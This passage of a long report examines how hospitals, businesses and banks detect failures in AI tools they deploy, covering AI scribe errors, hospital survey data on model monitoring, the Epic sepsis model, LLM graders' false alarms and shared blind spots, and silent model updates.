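| Passive reporting | Staff at any hospital | No | Most failures never become reports |
| Reporting by a sample of trained hospitals | Staff at those hospitals | Roughly, for failures that staff can see | Sees too few cases of rare failures |
| Active search of records | Nobody | Yes, if the records are good | Finds only what the search looks for |

An active search for a scribe's omissions could start with patients who were harmed. Software could list every patient who had an allergic reaction to a drug within a month of a visit, and a reviewer could then check whether the note from that visit mentioned the allergy. This would work even if no doctor had suspected the scribe. But the reviewer would still need the recording or transcript, and the search would miss patients who were harmed in other ways or went to a different hospital.

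With active surveillance, staff no longer have to notice each failure as it happens, but someone has to anticipate the failure and pay to search for it. Passive reports remain useful because they can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. The FDA's contract with ECRI to follow AI devices in hospitals is a move toward active surveillance.

### How to measure what goes unreported

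None of these studies directly measures how many AI failures go unreported. Researchers who start from MAUDE can count only the reports that were filed. GAO's survey came closer because it started from problems in hospitals, but it relied on what staff remembered, so it couldn't include problems they had missed. A direct measurement would have to start from a set of failures found independently of hospital staff.

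AI scribes would be a good subject, because a recording shows what the patient and doctor said. Researchers could recruit fifty hospitals, keep the recordings of 200 randomly chosen visits at each, and have trained reviewers compare all 10,000 signed notes and their first drafts with the recordings. At five minutes a note, this would take about 830 hours. The reviewers would have to follow the same written standard.

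The researchers could then follow each error through the four steps. If the doctor corrected the draft before signing it, she had noticed the error. They could briefly ask her about a random selection of corrections to learn whether she had recognized a mistake by the scribe or was just tidying the text. They could check the hospital's incident files and the integrator's complaint records to see whether anyone had investigated the cause, and search those files, ECRI's network and MAUDE to see whether anyone had reported the error.

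If errors were as common as in the simulated consultations that Fox and colleagues ran, about 3,100 of the drafts would contain at least one. If staff reported the errors in 1% of these drafts, the 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate would be about 0.7% to 1.4%. The real range would be wider, because a few enthusiastic doctors can account for many of the reports, as one user did at UCSF.

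Serious errors would be harder to study. If 1% of drafts had one, the reviewers would find about 100. If staff had reported none of them, the rule of three would put the true reporting rate below about 3%. That estimate would be precise enough to show that voluntary reporting wasn't working, but not to compare hospitals.

Doctors who know that researchers are checking their notes will probably read them more carefully. To reduce this effect, the researchers could keep recordings of every visit for several months and choose the sample only afterwards, so that nobody knew which visits would count. Patients would have to agree to this, and the hospital would have to suspend its deletion schedule before the first visit.

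## How many hospitals monitor their AI, and what they catch

Without such a study, the best national evidence on whether hospitals look for AI failures is self-reported. Every year the American Hospital Association sends the chief executives of US hospitals a questionnaire about information technology. The person who knows most about the subject, usually the chief information officer, fills it in. Since 2023 it has covered predictive AI, meaning models that estimate, for example, a patient's risk of falling or missing an appointment.

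### One survey, several figures

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), published by the federal office that funds the survey, gives the main results. In 2024, 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records. Of the hospitals that used it, 82% had checked at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own data, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after launch. Fewer did so for all or most of their models, with 71% checking accuracy, 57% checking bias and 58% evaluating or monitoring after launch.

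Other papers give different figures from the same questionnaires. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) puts monitoring at 58.1%, which matches the federal figure for all or most models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) puts it at 53.3%, but it also counts hospitals whose models run outside the records system, and those hospitals probably monitor less.

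| What counts as monitoring | Which hospitals | Share in 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring at least a few models | Those using predictive AI in their records system | 79% | Chang and colleagues |
| Monitoring all or most models | The same | 58% | Chang and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
| Monitoring all or most models | Those using predictive AI anywhere | 53% | Everson and colleagues |

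The share of hospitals that monitor their AI is four in five if checking any model counts, but barely half if a hospital must check most of its models. The lower figures are more useful here, because a hospital that monitors one model out of ten will miss most failures in the other nine. Everson and colleagues found that 46.7% of hospitals did all three checks for most of their models, while 32.6% did none of the three for most of their models.

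Older figures of 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias come from the 2023 survey. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating medical AI, reports them as percentages of 2,425 hospitals that use predictive models. But according to the University of Minnesota's *Research Brief*, 2,425 is the number of hospitals whose answers the researchers analyzed, and only about 65% of hospitals used such models.

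In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy, 21% didn't know about bias and 18% didn't know about monitoring. Subtracting these and the hospitals that did check leaves only 3% to 5% that answered "none". Many of the hospitals that didn't know probably do little or no checking, since their information chiefs would usually have heard of a thorough monitoring program.

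About half of hospitals didn't answer the survey. Huang and colleagues found that those hospitals were more often small, rural and independent. Researchers correct for this by giving more weight to similar hospitals that did reply. But the weights can't correct for the possibility that a rural hospital with someone free to fill in a long questionnaire may also be more likely to have someone free to check its AI.

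### What a "yes" leaves out

The survey asks what share of a hospital's models have been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". One of the three kinds of evaluation it lists is "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". A hospital could truthfully report this kind whether it tested a model once, a month after launch, or compares every prediction with the patient's outcome and reviews the results weekly. The survey doesn't ask how many cases the hospital checked, when it last checked, what it found or whether it changed anything.

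The words "or health system" also allow all twenty hospitals in a chain to answer yes if the chain tests a model only at its largest site, although the other nineteen have learned nothing about how the model performs on their own patients. The answers from for-profit hospitals suggest that something like this happens. In 2024, 83% of them said they checked most models for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% after launch. In 2023, the figures for accuracy and bias were both 85%. Other kinds of hospital check accuracy much more often than bias. The for-profit figures may be so similar because a few head offices answered for many hospitals at once.

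Huang and colleagues report that the share of hospitals that didn't know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. An increase that large in one year may partly reflect how people filled in the form. Still, a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model will have trouble reporting a failure to the developer.

Most hospitals have made somebody responsible for evaluating their predictive AI. In 2024, 66% had a committee or task force for it, 60% held department leaders accountable, and only 3% named nobody. Three-quarters named more than one party. Several parties may check each model, or each may assume that another has checked it.

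### Which hospitals check least

The survey results vary more with whether a hospital belongs to a larger system than with its size. The figures below, from Chang and colleagues, are the share of hospitals using predictive AI that ran each check on all or most of their models in 2024. Critical access hospitals are remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
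|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multihospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Customer of the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another records vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap between system hospitals and independent hospitals widened between 2023 and 2024. The share that checked most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system hospitals and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

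Small hospitals fall behind on monitoring partly because of the sample size it requires. The number of cases needed to detect a given rise in errors depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the hospital's size. To detect a doubling of serious errors, a 20-bed hospital has to review as many notes as an 800-bed one, but it has far fewer people to review them and may take years to produce that many. A hospital system can divide the work among its members, which is efficient for finding a fault they share but may hide one that affects a single site.

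Small hospitals also depend more on the company that supplies their records software. Of the critical access hospitals that used predictive AI, 90% had models from their records vendor. Among independent hospitals, 23% had built any of their own, compared with 55% of hospitals in systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in the 2023 survey, hospitals that built models were more likely to test them. A hospital that can build a model employs people who know how to test one, and it has no vendor to rely on for the testing.

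In the table, though, customers of the leading vendor, Epic, check their models more than other hospitals do. This doesn't show that relying on a vendor makes a hospital more careful, because Chang and colleagues' comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups. If Epic's customers are more often large hospitals in well-funded systems, money and staff could explain the result.

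The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons that researchers on the 2023 analysis suggested for hospitals skipping these checks: cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial reward, underestimating the harm and a belief that nobody requires them. Money is clearly part of the reason. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* describes a 2025 survey of health systems' finance chiefs in which only half said they had enough resources to put AI tools in place. In the same survey, 70% had some kind of process for governing AI, up from 41% a year earlier.

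### Generative AI

All of these figures concern predictive models. Hospitals have since adopted generative AI much faster than they adopted those. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, and 73% used AI to write notes from recorded visits. The share using generative AI tools built into the records system roughly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

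There seem to be no published national figures on how many hospitals monitor these tools. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked about this monitoring separately from the monitoring of predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues analyzed that survey, but their paper covers which tools hospitals use and where they get them, not how they monitor them. The American Hospital Association (2026) repeated the question this year.

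The answers, when they appear, may not show whether hospitals check their AI for errors. The questionnaire counts monitoring of "accuracy, bias or impact", so a hospital that tracks only how many minutes its AI scribe saves could say that it monitors the scribe. The questionnaire's example of accuracy is "usefulness of generated text", and a doctor can find a note very useful even though it omits an allergy.

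The 2024 survey gives a rough idea of how prepared hospitals were. About 76% used predictive models, and about two-thirds of those, or about 51% of all hospitals, did at least one of the three checks on most of their models. A year later, 77% of hospitals used generative AI. So at least 26% of all hospitals were using it even though, in 2024, they either had no predictive models or ran none of the checks on most of them. Some may have started checking since then, but many hospitals evidently adopted generative AI, which is harder to monitor, before they had a routine for checking predictive models.

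Everson and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals that did only one kind of check on most of their predictive models already used generative AI in 2024, and another 18% planned to start within a year. Among hospitals that did all three kinds, 40% already used it and another 40% planned to start within a year. The most thorough hospitals seem to have waited a little longer, though a survey taken at one time can't show that their caution was the reason.

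More than half of hospitals using predictive AI had built at least some of it themselves, but only 29% of those using generative AI had. Richwine and colleagues think that even those 29% were mostly adapting commercial models, for example by writing prompts for them. If hospitals test what they build more than what they buy, they will probably test generative AI less than predictive AI. Hospitals that use generative AI also have more to test, since they use it for an average of four different tasks.

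### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can keep using a failing prediction tool for a long time if they don't monitor it. The best-known example is Epic's sepsis model, which scored patients on their risk of sepsis so that staff could treat them early. Hospitals were already using the model when University of Michigan researchers tested it against patients' records. In 2021 they reported an AUROC of 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as far below the advertised performance.

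AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. For sepsis, it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, so a model at 0.63 puts more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the hospital sets the alarm to go off for 20% of those who don't, a model with an AUROC of 0.63 would catch about 18 of the 50 cases and raise 190 false alarms. About one alarm in twelve would be right. A model with an AUROC of 0.80 would catch about 32 cases with the same number of false alarms. These estimates assume that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of the same width.

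False alarms also do harm. In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) write that poorly validated sepsis tools have produced so many alerts that clinicians respond less to patients who really are getting worse.

A hospital wouldn't have needed much data to discover this. With 2,000 admissions, 100 of them with sepsis, the margin of error around an AUROC of 0.63 is about 0.06 either way, which is small enough to tell 0.63 from 0.80. Many hospitals would have had those records already, and once someone had settled how to define sepsis, a computer could have done the comparison without anyone reading a chart. People with access to a hospital's records did find a failure that the developer's published figures had not revealed. But it took an academic study to make the problem widely known, even though any fair-sized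 hospital using the model could have found it. Other hospitals may have measured the same thing and said nothing, or just adjusted the alarm.

Since then, Epic has made plans to tune the model to each hospital's patients, and a federal rule has required developers of certified health software to give users information for evaluating predictive tools. More hospitals also say they now test most of their models for accuracy. But the survey doesn't record the results of those tests, so a hospital that measured 0.63 and one that measured 0.83 would give the same answer.

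Conteh and colleagues also describe a widely used algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were and so kept many of them out of programs offering extra care. A hospital that looked only at the overall figures could have missed this error, so it matters that fewer hospitals check for bias than for accuracy.

### Why notes are harder to check than risk scores

A hospital can check sepsis scores against whether patients developed sepsis, but it has no comparable way to check clinic notes. Although doctors sometimes disagree about a sepsis diagnosis, the hospital can settle on one definition and apply it to thousands of patients at once.

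Two good doctors will write different notes about the same patient, and both may be fine. Software that compares an AI's note with a doctor's word by word will mark down harmless rephrasing. It may also give a high score to a note with a dangerous error, because "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word. So someone with clinical training has to read the note and decide what matters.

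That person also needs something to check the note against. If a hospital keeps recordings for 30 days, the longest UCSF keeps them, and reviews its notes every three months, about two-thirds of the recordings will be gone before the review starts. A hospital could avoid this quite easily by choosing a few visits at random each week and keeping only those recordings until a reviewer finishes with them. It would have to plan ahead and get patients' permission.

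A hospital that checked 100 notes a month at five minutes each would spend 100 hours a year reading them. Doing the same for each of four uses of generative AI would take 400 hours a year, or $60,000 if an hour of a clinician's time costs $150. A large hospital could afford that, but the checks would provide little certainty. By the earlier estimates, it would take over three months to collect enough notes to detect a rise in omissions from 18% to 27% of notes. Detecting a doubling of serious errors from 1% to 2% would require almost two years of notes from after the update alone, and the vendor would probably have updated the scribe again by then.

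Five minutes may not be enough to review other kinds of text. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarizes a study by Bodanki and colleagues of a generative AI tool built into patients' electronic records. Doctors found the tool easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of the records. To find out what the tool ignored, a reviewer has to read the record herself, which could take an hour for a patient with a long illness.

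A hospital also can't use an error rate from another study as its benchmark. The tool that Bodanki and colleagues tested invented things 12% of the time. Doctors at Davis found invented content in 11.5% of AI-written notes and omissions in 18%, while Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3%. The first two figures come from different tools doing different work, and Fox and colleagues showed how much a rate can change with how strict the reviewers are. A hospital that counts errors in 20% of its own notes can't tell from these studies whether its scribe is better or worse than usual. It can only keep its own reviewing standard fixed and watch for changes in its error rate.

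### What hospitals have caught

Published accounts of hospitals catching failures through routine monitoring are rare. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), which searched four databases up to February 2026, found 18 studies of how medical AI performs after development. Some followed a tool in live use, while others ran a model in the background without letting it affect patients, or examined monitoring methods or how hospitals organize oversight. The studies of live monitoring came mostly from radiology and from rich countries. The problems reported included extra work, signs that staff trusted the AI too readily, and conclusions that didn't match the AI's own reasoning.

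Hospitals surely catch more than this. El Arab and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, so they would have missed hospitals' internal reports. A hospital that finds a fault and gets the vendor to fix it has little reason to publish a paper about it, and its lawyers may prefer that it not publish one. But Conteh and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of how US hospitals govern AI and also concluded that hospitals underuse continuous monitoring and fail to analyze bias in particular groups of patients.

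There is good evidence that hospitals can find errors when they look for them. The scribe studies at Davis and UCSF both found errors without access to the model. But these are academic medical centers, which employ researchers and have a reason to publish. Bodanki and colleagues' study has 31 authors. That number doesn't measure the hours they worked, but few community hospitals could assemble such a group for one tool.

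These projects were also temporary studies. They show that a hospital can measure how often a tool goes wrong during a few months of close attention, but routine monitoring also has to detect unexpected changes long after such a study would have ended. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring led to more action when the hospital had decided beforehand who would respond to a warning and how. A dashboard that shows omissions rising is of little use if nobody has the authority to switch off the scribe or knows how to contact the vendor.

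Hospitals may get better at monitoring as they gain experience. Most have had generative AI for less than three years, and the share checking most of their predictive models for accuracy rose by eight percentage points in one year. Monitoring may also get cheaper if AI becomes good enough to do the first reading, though it would have to get much better at spotting omissions.

### Planting errors

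The most direct way to measure how many AI failures a hospital misses is to create some deliberately and count how many it finds. Surveys can't measure this, because hospitals don't know how many they miss.

To test whether doctors catch single errors, researchers could plant mistakes in AI-written drafts, such as removing an allergy from one and swapping a drug in another, and see whether doctors correct them. To keep patients safe, they could use actors as patients or have a second person stop any signed note that still contains a planted error. Doctors would agree to take part without knowing which drafts had been altered.

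The results would also let researchers estimate how many real errors doctors miss. Suppose researchers plant 200 errors and the doctors find 60 of them, or 30%. If the doctors also find 45 real errors in the same notes, and real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 150 real errors (45 divided by 0.3), of which doctors missed about 105. Allowing for chance in the detection rate, the total could be from about 125 to 190. The weak point is the assumption that both kinds of error are equally easy to spot. Planted errors that are too obvious would overstate the share of real errors doctors catch, so researchers should copy them from real errors found in earlier studies.

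Testing a hospital's monitoring program is safer, because it doesn't require altering patients' records. The researchers could give the monitoring software copies of the notes with allergies removed from one in twenty, starting on a date the staff don't know, while doctors keep using the originals. They could then see whether anyone notices, how many days it takes, whether staff recognize a failure or attribute it to a change in patients, and whether they contact the vendor. This covers all four steps of detection. The researchers should also count false alarms in months when they change nothing, because a program that raises an alarm every week would catch every planted fault but soon exhaust the staff.

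The same method works for predictive models. Researchers could shuffle some patients' results in a copy of the sepsis scores, so that the AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.63, then feed the copy to the monitoring program and see how long the hospital takes to notice.

A few hundred hospitals chosen at random would be enough for a national estimate, provided they included independent and rural ones. The researchers could then compare each hospital's result with its answers to the annual survey. If hospitals that say they monitor most of their models find the planted faults much more often than the others, the survey is a reasonable guide to which hospitals actually monitor their AI. If they do no better, the 58% figure reflects how many hospitals have a monitoring policy and is a poor guide to how many would notice a failure.

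## How companies outside medicine monitor the models they use

Software companies and banks might be better than hospitals at monitoring models they didn't build, because hospitals mostly buy finished products and employ few people who can test them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on ordinary businesses. It covers AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had built agents. They also ran an online survey and analyzed the 86 of 306 replies that concerned systems in production or in a pilot.

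Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 built their products on another company's closed model, and 14 did not train their model further. The teams using closed models could see their own prompts and outputs but not the inside of the model, much like a company that makes an AI scribe.

When asked how they evaluate their agents, 74% of respondents said that people check the outputs, 52% used a second model to grade them, and 42% used fixed rules, such as a test that an answer has the right format. Only 31 people answered this question, so the 74% represents 23 people, with an uncertainty range of about 57% to 86%. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so their answers don't show which one they relied on most.

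A human check often means that an expert approves each output before anyone acts on it. In one case, engineers decide whether to apply the fixes an agent recommends for software problems. This has the same weaknesses as a doctor signing a draft note. Reviewers can defer to a wrong suggestion, as the radiologists did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and approving outputs one at a time doesn't produce an error rate unless somebody records the corrections. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, also have doubts about human checks and think a firm's overall accountability matters more.

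Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known right answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring in production, and A/B tests, which compare how different versions do with different users. Some had good reasons for not having a benchmark. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams had spent months collecting and labeling their own. Another team customized its product so heavily for each client that no single benchmark would fit them all.

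Many teams also learn about mistakes slowly. Pan and colleagues describe an AI insurance agent whose errors are discovered only through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's care. Programming is an exception, because a computer can run the code and test it within minutes.

These teams are probably better at monitoring than most. The researchers found them through professional networks and AI events, and studied agents that had reached deployment. The researchers describe their results as evidence of how leading teams work, not as estimates for all businesses. A company that buys a finished agent may do much less monitoring.

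Later work suggests the same but doesn't supply better numbers. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) is based on interviews with 19 people who build products on existing models, in fields from law to education. These builders have to judge qualities that depend on context and are often hard to define. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organizations have a reliable way to assess the quality of outputs in production beyond basic error rates and response times. Those measures would miss a fluent wrong answer that arrives on time and triggers no error message.

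### Banks

Banks should be the strongest case for leaving detection to deployers, because US regulators issued detailed guidance in 2011 on validating models, including models that banks buy. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Under the guidance, the bank should normally validate the model before using it. Staff check its "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. They also do "outcomes analysis", comparing its predictions with what happened. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 3% chance of default and 6% defaulted, it probably needs adjusting. The bank keeps monitoring the model as its customers and the economy change. The people who validate and monitor the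 model should be expert, independent enough to be objective, and influential enough to get it changed.

The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still want the bank to learn what it can about the model's design and compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. This is good evidence that a deployer can detect failures in a model it can't inspect, at least when the outcome eventually becomes known. The guidance also recommends that banks keep an inventory of their models and watch for anything that could make several of them fail at once, such as shared data.

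However, the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They say only that a bank's existing risk management should guide how it controls such tools. The method would also be hard to apply to them, because the agencies define a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a chatbot's explanation of a mortgage isn't an estimate the bank can later compare with an outcome.

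The guidance also isn't binding. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for not following it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* notes that the agencies promised to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

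The Bank of England's 2023 principles for managing models apply to any technology and deliberately include factors relevant to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers meetings the Bank held with firms in late 2025, reports that traditional validation methods were delaying the use of AI. It lists minimum standards for outside AI suppliers among the proposed remedies.

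### What British financial firms report

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey financial firms about AI every two years or so. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms. Of those using AI or planning to, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used and 34% claimed a "complete understanding". The report attributes the partial understanding largely to models from other companies, which firms understood less well than their own. Three companies accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022, so the models at many firms may have the same faults.

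A firm can detect a model's failures without fully understanding how the model works. A bank, for example, can count wrong answers without knowing why the model gives them. But a firm with only a partial understanding will find it harder to identify the cause of a failure, and may not know where to look for mistakes.

The newer round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 completed the full survey. Outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems, but 53% of those that firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. Generative AI made up 56% of all systems. About a third of respondents said limited transparency held back their use of outside AI.

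Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. In another survey, in 2024, 88% of firms using AI said they tracked accuracy or related measures. The surveys asked different questions of different firms, so monitoring hasn't necessarily declined. A firm could also measure a model's accuracy once, before launch, without monitoring it afterwards.

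The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. These problems have persisted even though financial firms have a strong incentive to fix them. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports that firms and vendors still disagree over who is accountable, but notes that the firm remains liable under established regulatory standards.

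### The usual tools

A bank that rents a language model to answer customers' questions about fees and loans would typically monitor the answers with some combination of five tools.

The bank starts by *logging*. For each answer, its software saves the customer's question, the bank's own prompt, any documents the model received, the answer and the time. It should also save the model's version, if the supplier provides one. The bank needs these logs to investigate failures, although logging alone doesn't detect them. Logs can be sensitive, since 69% of the agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues retrieved confidential data.

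In *sampled human review*, an employee checks a random selection of answers against the bank's price list. This works well for common errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, a sample of 500 will usually give an estimate within about three percentage points of the true rate. If only one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the same sample has a 39% chance of containing at least one error, and the bank would need to check about 3,000 answers to raise that chance to 95%.

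A *fixed test set* is a list of questions with agreed answers, which a company puts to its system before launch and at intervals afterwards. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often started with a small set and added real questions as users asked them, with experts reviewing the additions. When the questions stay the same between runs, a fall in the score suggests that the system has changed, rather than the questions customers ask. But the set can't catch errors on questions it doesn't include.

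*User complaints* are easy to collect and can reveal kinds of failure that the bank didn't anticipate, but they are sparse. A customer who is told the wrong fee may never find out, and even doctors at UCSF, who could tell when a note was wrong, commented on fewer than 1% of visits.

The newest tool is a *grader*, a second model that takes the question and the answer and evaluates the answer against written criteria. Engineers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". A grader can evaluate every answer, which is impractical for people. All the interviewed teams that used one paired it with human review. On some teams, the grader gave each answer a confidence score, experts checked the low-scoring answers, and the team also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. That sample is essential because it can reveal errors the grader missed.

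### Why most alarms are false

Even a good grader raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the bank's model gives a million answers, of which 1,000 are wrong, and the grader flags 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the good ones. It flags 900 wrong answers and 19,980 good ones, so only about 4% of the flagged answers are wrong. At two minutes each, employees would need almost 700 hours to read all 20,880, and they might stop reading carefully long before the end.

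The share of real flags depends heavily on how common failures are. The table uses the same grader throughout.

| Wrong answers per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |

A grader is still useful even if only 4% of the answers it flags are wrong. Employees who read all 20,880 flagged answers would find 900 errors, compared with about 21 if they read the same number of answers chosen at random. The bank might reasonably pay for this review if a wrong answer could cause a customer to lose her house, but probably not if it misstates a branch's opening hours.

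Accuracy is a misleading measure of such a grader. This one is right about 98% of the time, but a grader that approved every answer would be right 99.9% of the time. A bank that buys a grader should therefore ask how many errors it catches and how many good answers it flags.

### How good graders are

Catching 90% of errors is optimistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared graders with human reviewers on agents that handle transactions over several turns of conversation, and found that the graders caught one in five failures. If the bank's grader did the same and flagged as many good answers as before, only 1% of the answers it flagged would be errors, and it would miss 800 of the 1,000 errors. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which graders correctly rejected fewer than a quarter of bad outputs, and an earlier one in which GPT-4 and Claude found far fewer errors than people did. Asking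 the same model several times and combining its answers didn't help.

How well a grader tells good answers from bad depends a lot on what it can see. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers caught and the share of good answers passed, so random guessing scores 0.5. In one comparison, graders that could see the source document scored at least 0.775, and graders that couldn't see it scored at most 0.587. Using a more capable model made almost no difference for graders without the source, which scored 0.575, 0.565 and 0.587 in order of increasing capability.

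In a related test, graders without the source caught between 69% and 75% of the errors, but the paper's other figures imply that only about one in eight or nine of their flags was correct. An Opus model from Anthropic without the source did worse overall than a Gemini model from Google that had it. The bank would thus gain more by giving its grader the price list than by paying for a better grader. Even with the source, though, the AI checkers in the companion study by Fox and colleagues performed near chance at spotting omissions.

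A company that knows how often its grader errs can correct for it. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most companies and researchers who use graders either treat the verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes. A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 estimates the true failure rate as

(flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate).

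In the bank's case this is (2.088% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But the bank has to know the false alarm rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 1.9%, it would estimate more than 2,100 errors instead of 1,000, and if it believed 2.1%, it would get a negative number. To measure the rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 75,000 good answers. The correction works much better for common failures. If 10% of answers were wrong, the same 0.1-point mistake in the false alarm rate would barely change the estimate.

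### Whether a grader shares the model's blind spots

A second grader can check the flags to reduce false alarms, but graders don't make their mistakes independently. If they did, and the second grader had the same error rates as the first, about 1,200 of the 20,880 flags would remain, and two-thirds of those would mark real failures.

Kim and colleagues found that graders tend to pass wrong answers that they would also have given, especially when grading models from their own company or family. A bank that has a model grade its own answers should therefore expect the grader to miss many of the model's mistakes, especially those caused by gaps in knowledge. If the model wrongly states that a loan has no early repayment charge, a grader built on the same model will probably accept the answer unless the bank gives it the loan terms.

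Using a grader from a different supplier is of limited help, because graders tend to share the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader. Both kinds of grader agreed with each other more than with human raters. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher effort settings, and switching to each company's more capable model didn't remove the pattern. Passing cases from one grader to another brought only small gains.

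Some of these shared "errors" may be the fault of the human raters, who can disagree with each other or follow unwritten conventions. The study couldn't separate these problems from faults that the graders had in common. Either way, agreement between two graders is weak evidence that an answer is right, so a bank's employees still need to check some of the answers that both graders passed.

### Which failures these tools can find

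A company with all five tools is well equipped for some of the six kinds of failure and poorly equipped for others.

| Failure | Can the company find it? | Most useful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Single wrong output | Often, if the checker has the source | Grader or human approval |
| Poor performance on local cases | Yes, if errors are common | Sampled human review |
| Change of version | Often, if the change affects the test questions | Fixed test set |
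| Serving fault | It may see the effect, but seldom the cause | Fixed test set and logs |
| Rare error shared by all users | Seldom | Complaints, followed by a search of the logs |
| Behavior that looks normal in any one output | Only if someone examines the totals | Logs |

Even a large company has difficulty detecting rare errors, because the grader's false alarms far outnumber them. The bank has the best chance of finding them when a complaint identifies what to search for in its logs.

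Tools that judge answers one at a time can all miss behavior that looks normal in any single output. If a bank's model tends to mention the most expensive loan first, only a count across the logs would show it. Interpreting that count would also require knowing how often a fair adviser would recommend each loan, which depends on what the customers needed.

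## Whether a deployer can tell that the model has changed

A company that rents a language model usually uses it through an application programming interface (API), which lets the company's software send requests and receive answers. Each request includes the model's name. The model's behavior can change while the name stays the same, and a company that doesn't know when it changed will struggle to explain a sudden rise in errors.

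### How behavior changes under one name

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish changes to the model from changes to the system around it. A developer can change the model's weights by training it further. A host can also store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization). Rounding billions of weights, for example from 0.73124 to 0.73, makes the model use less memory and cost less to run, but changes some of its answers.

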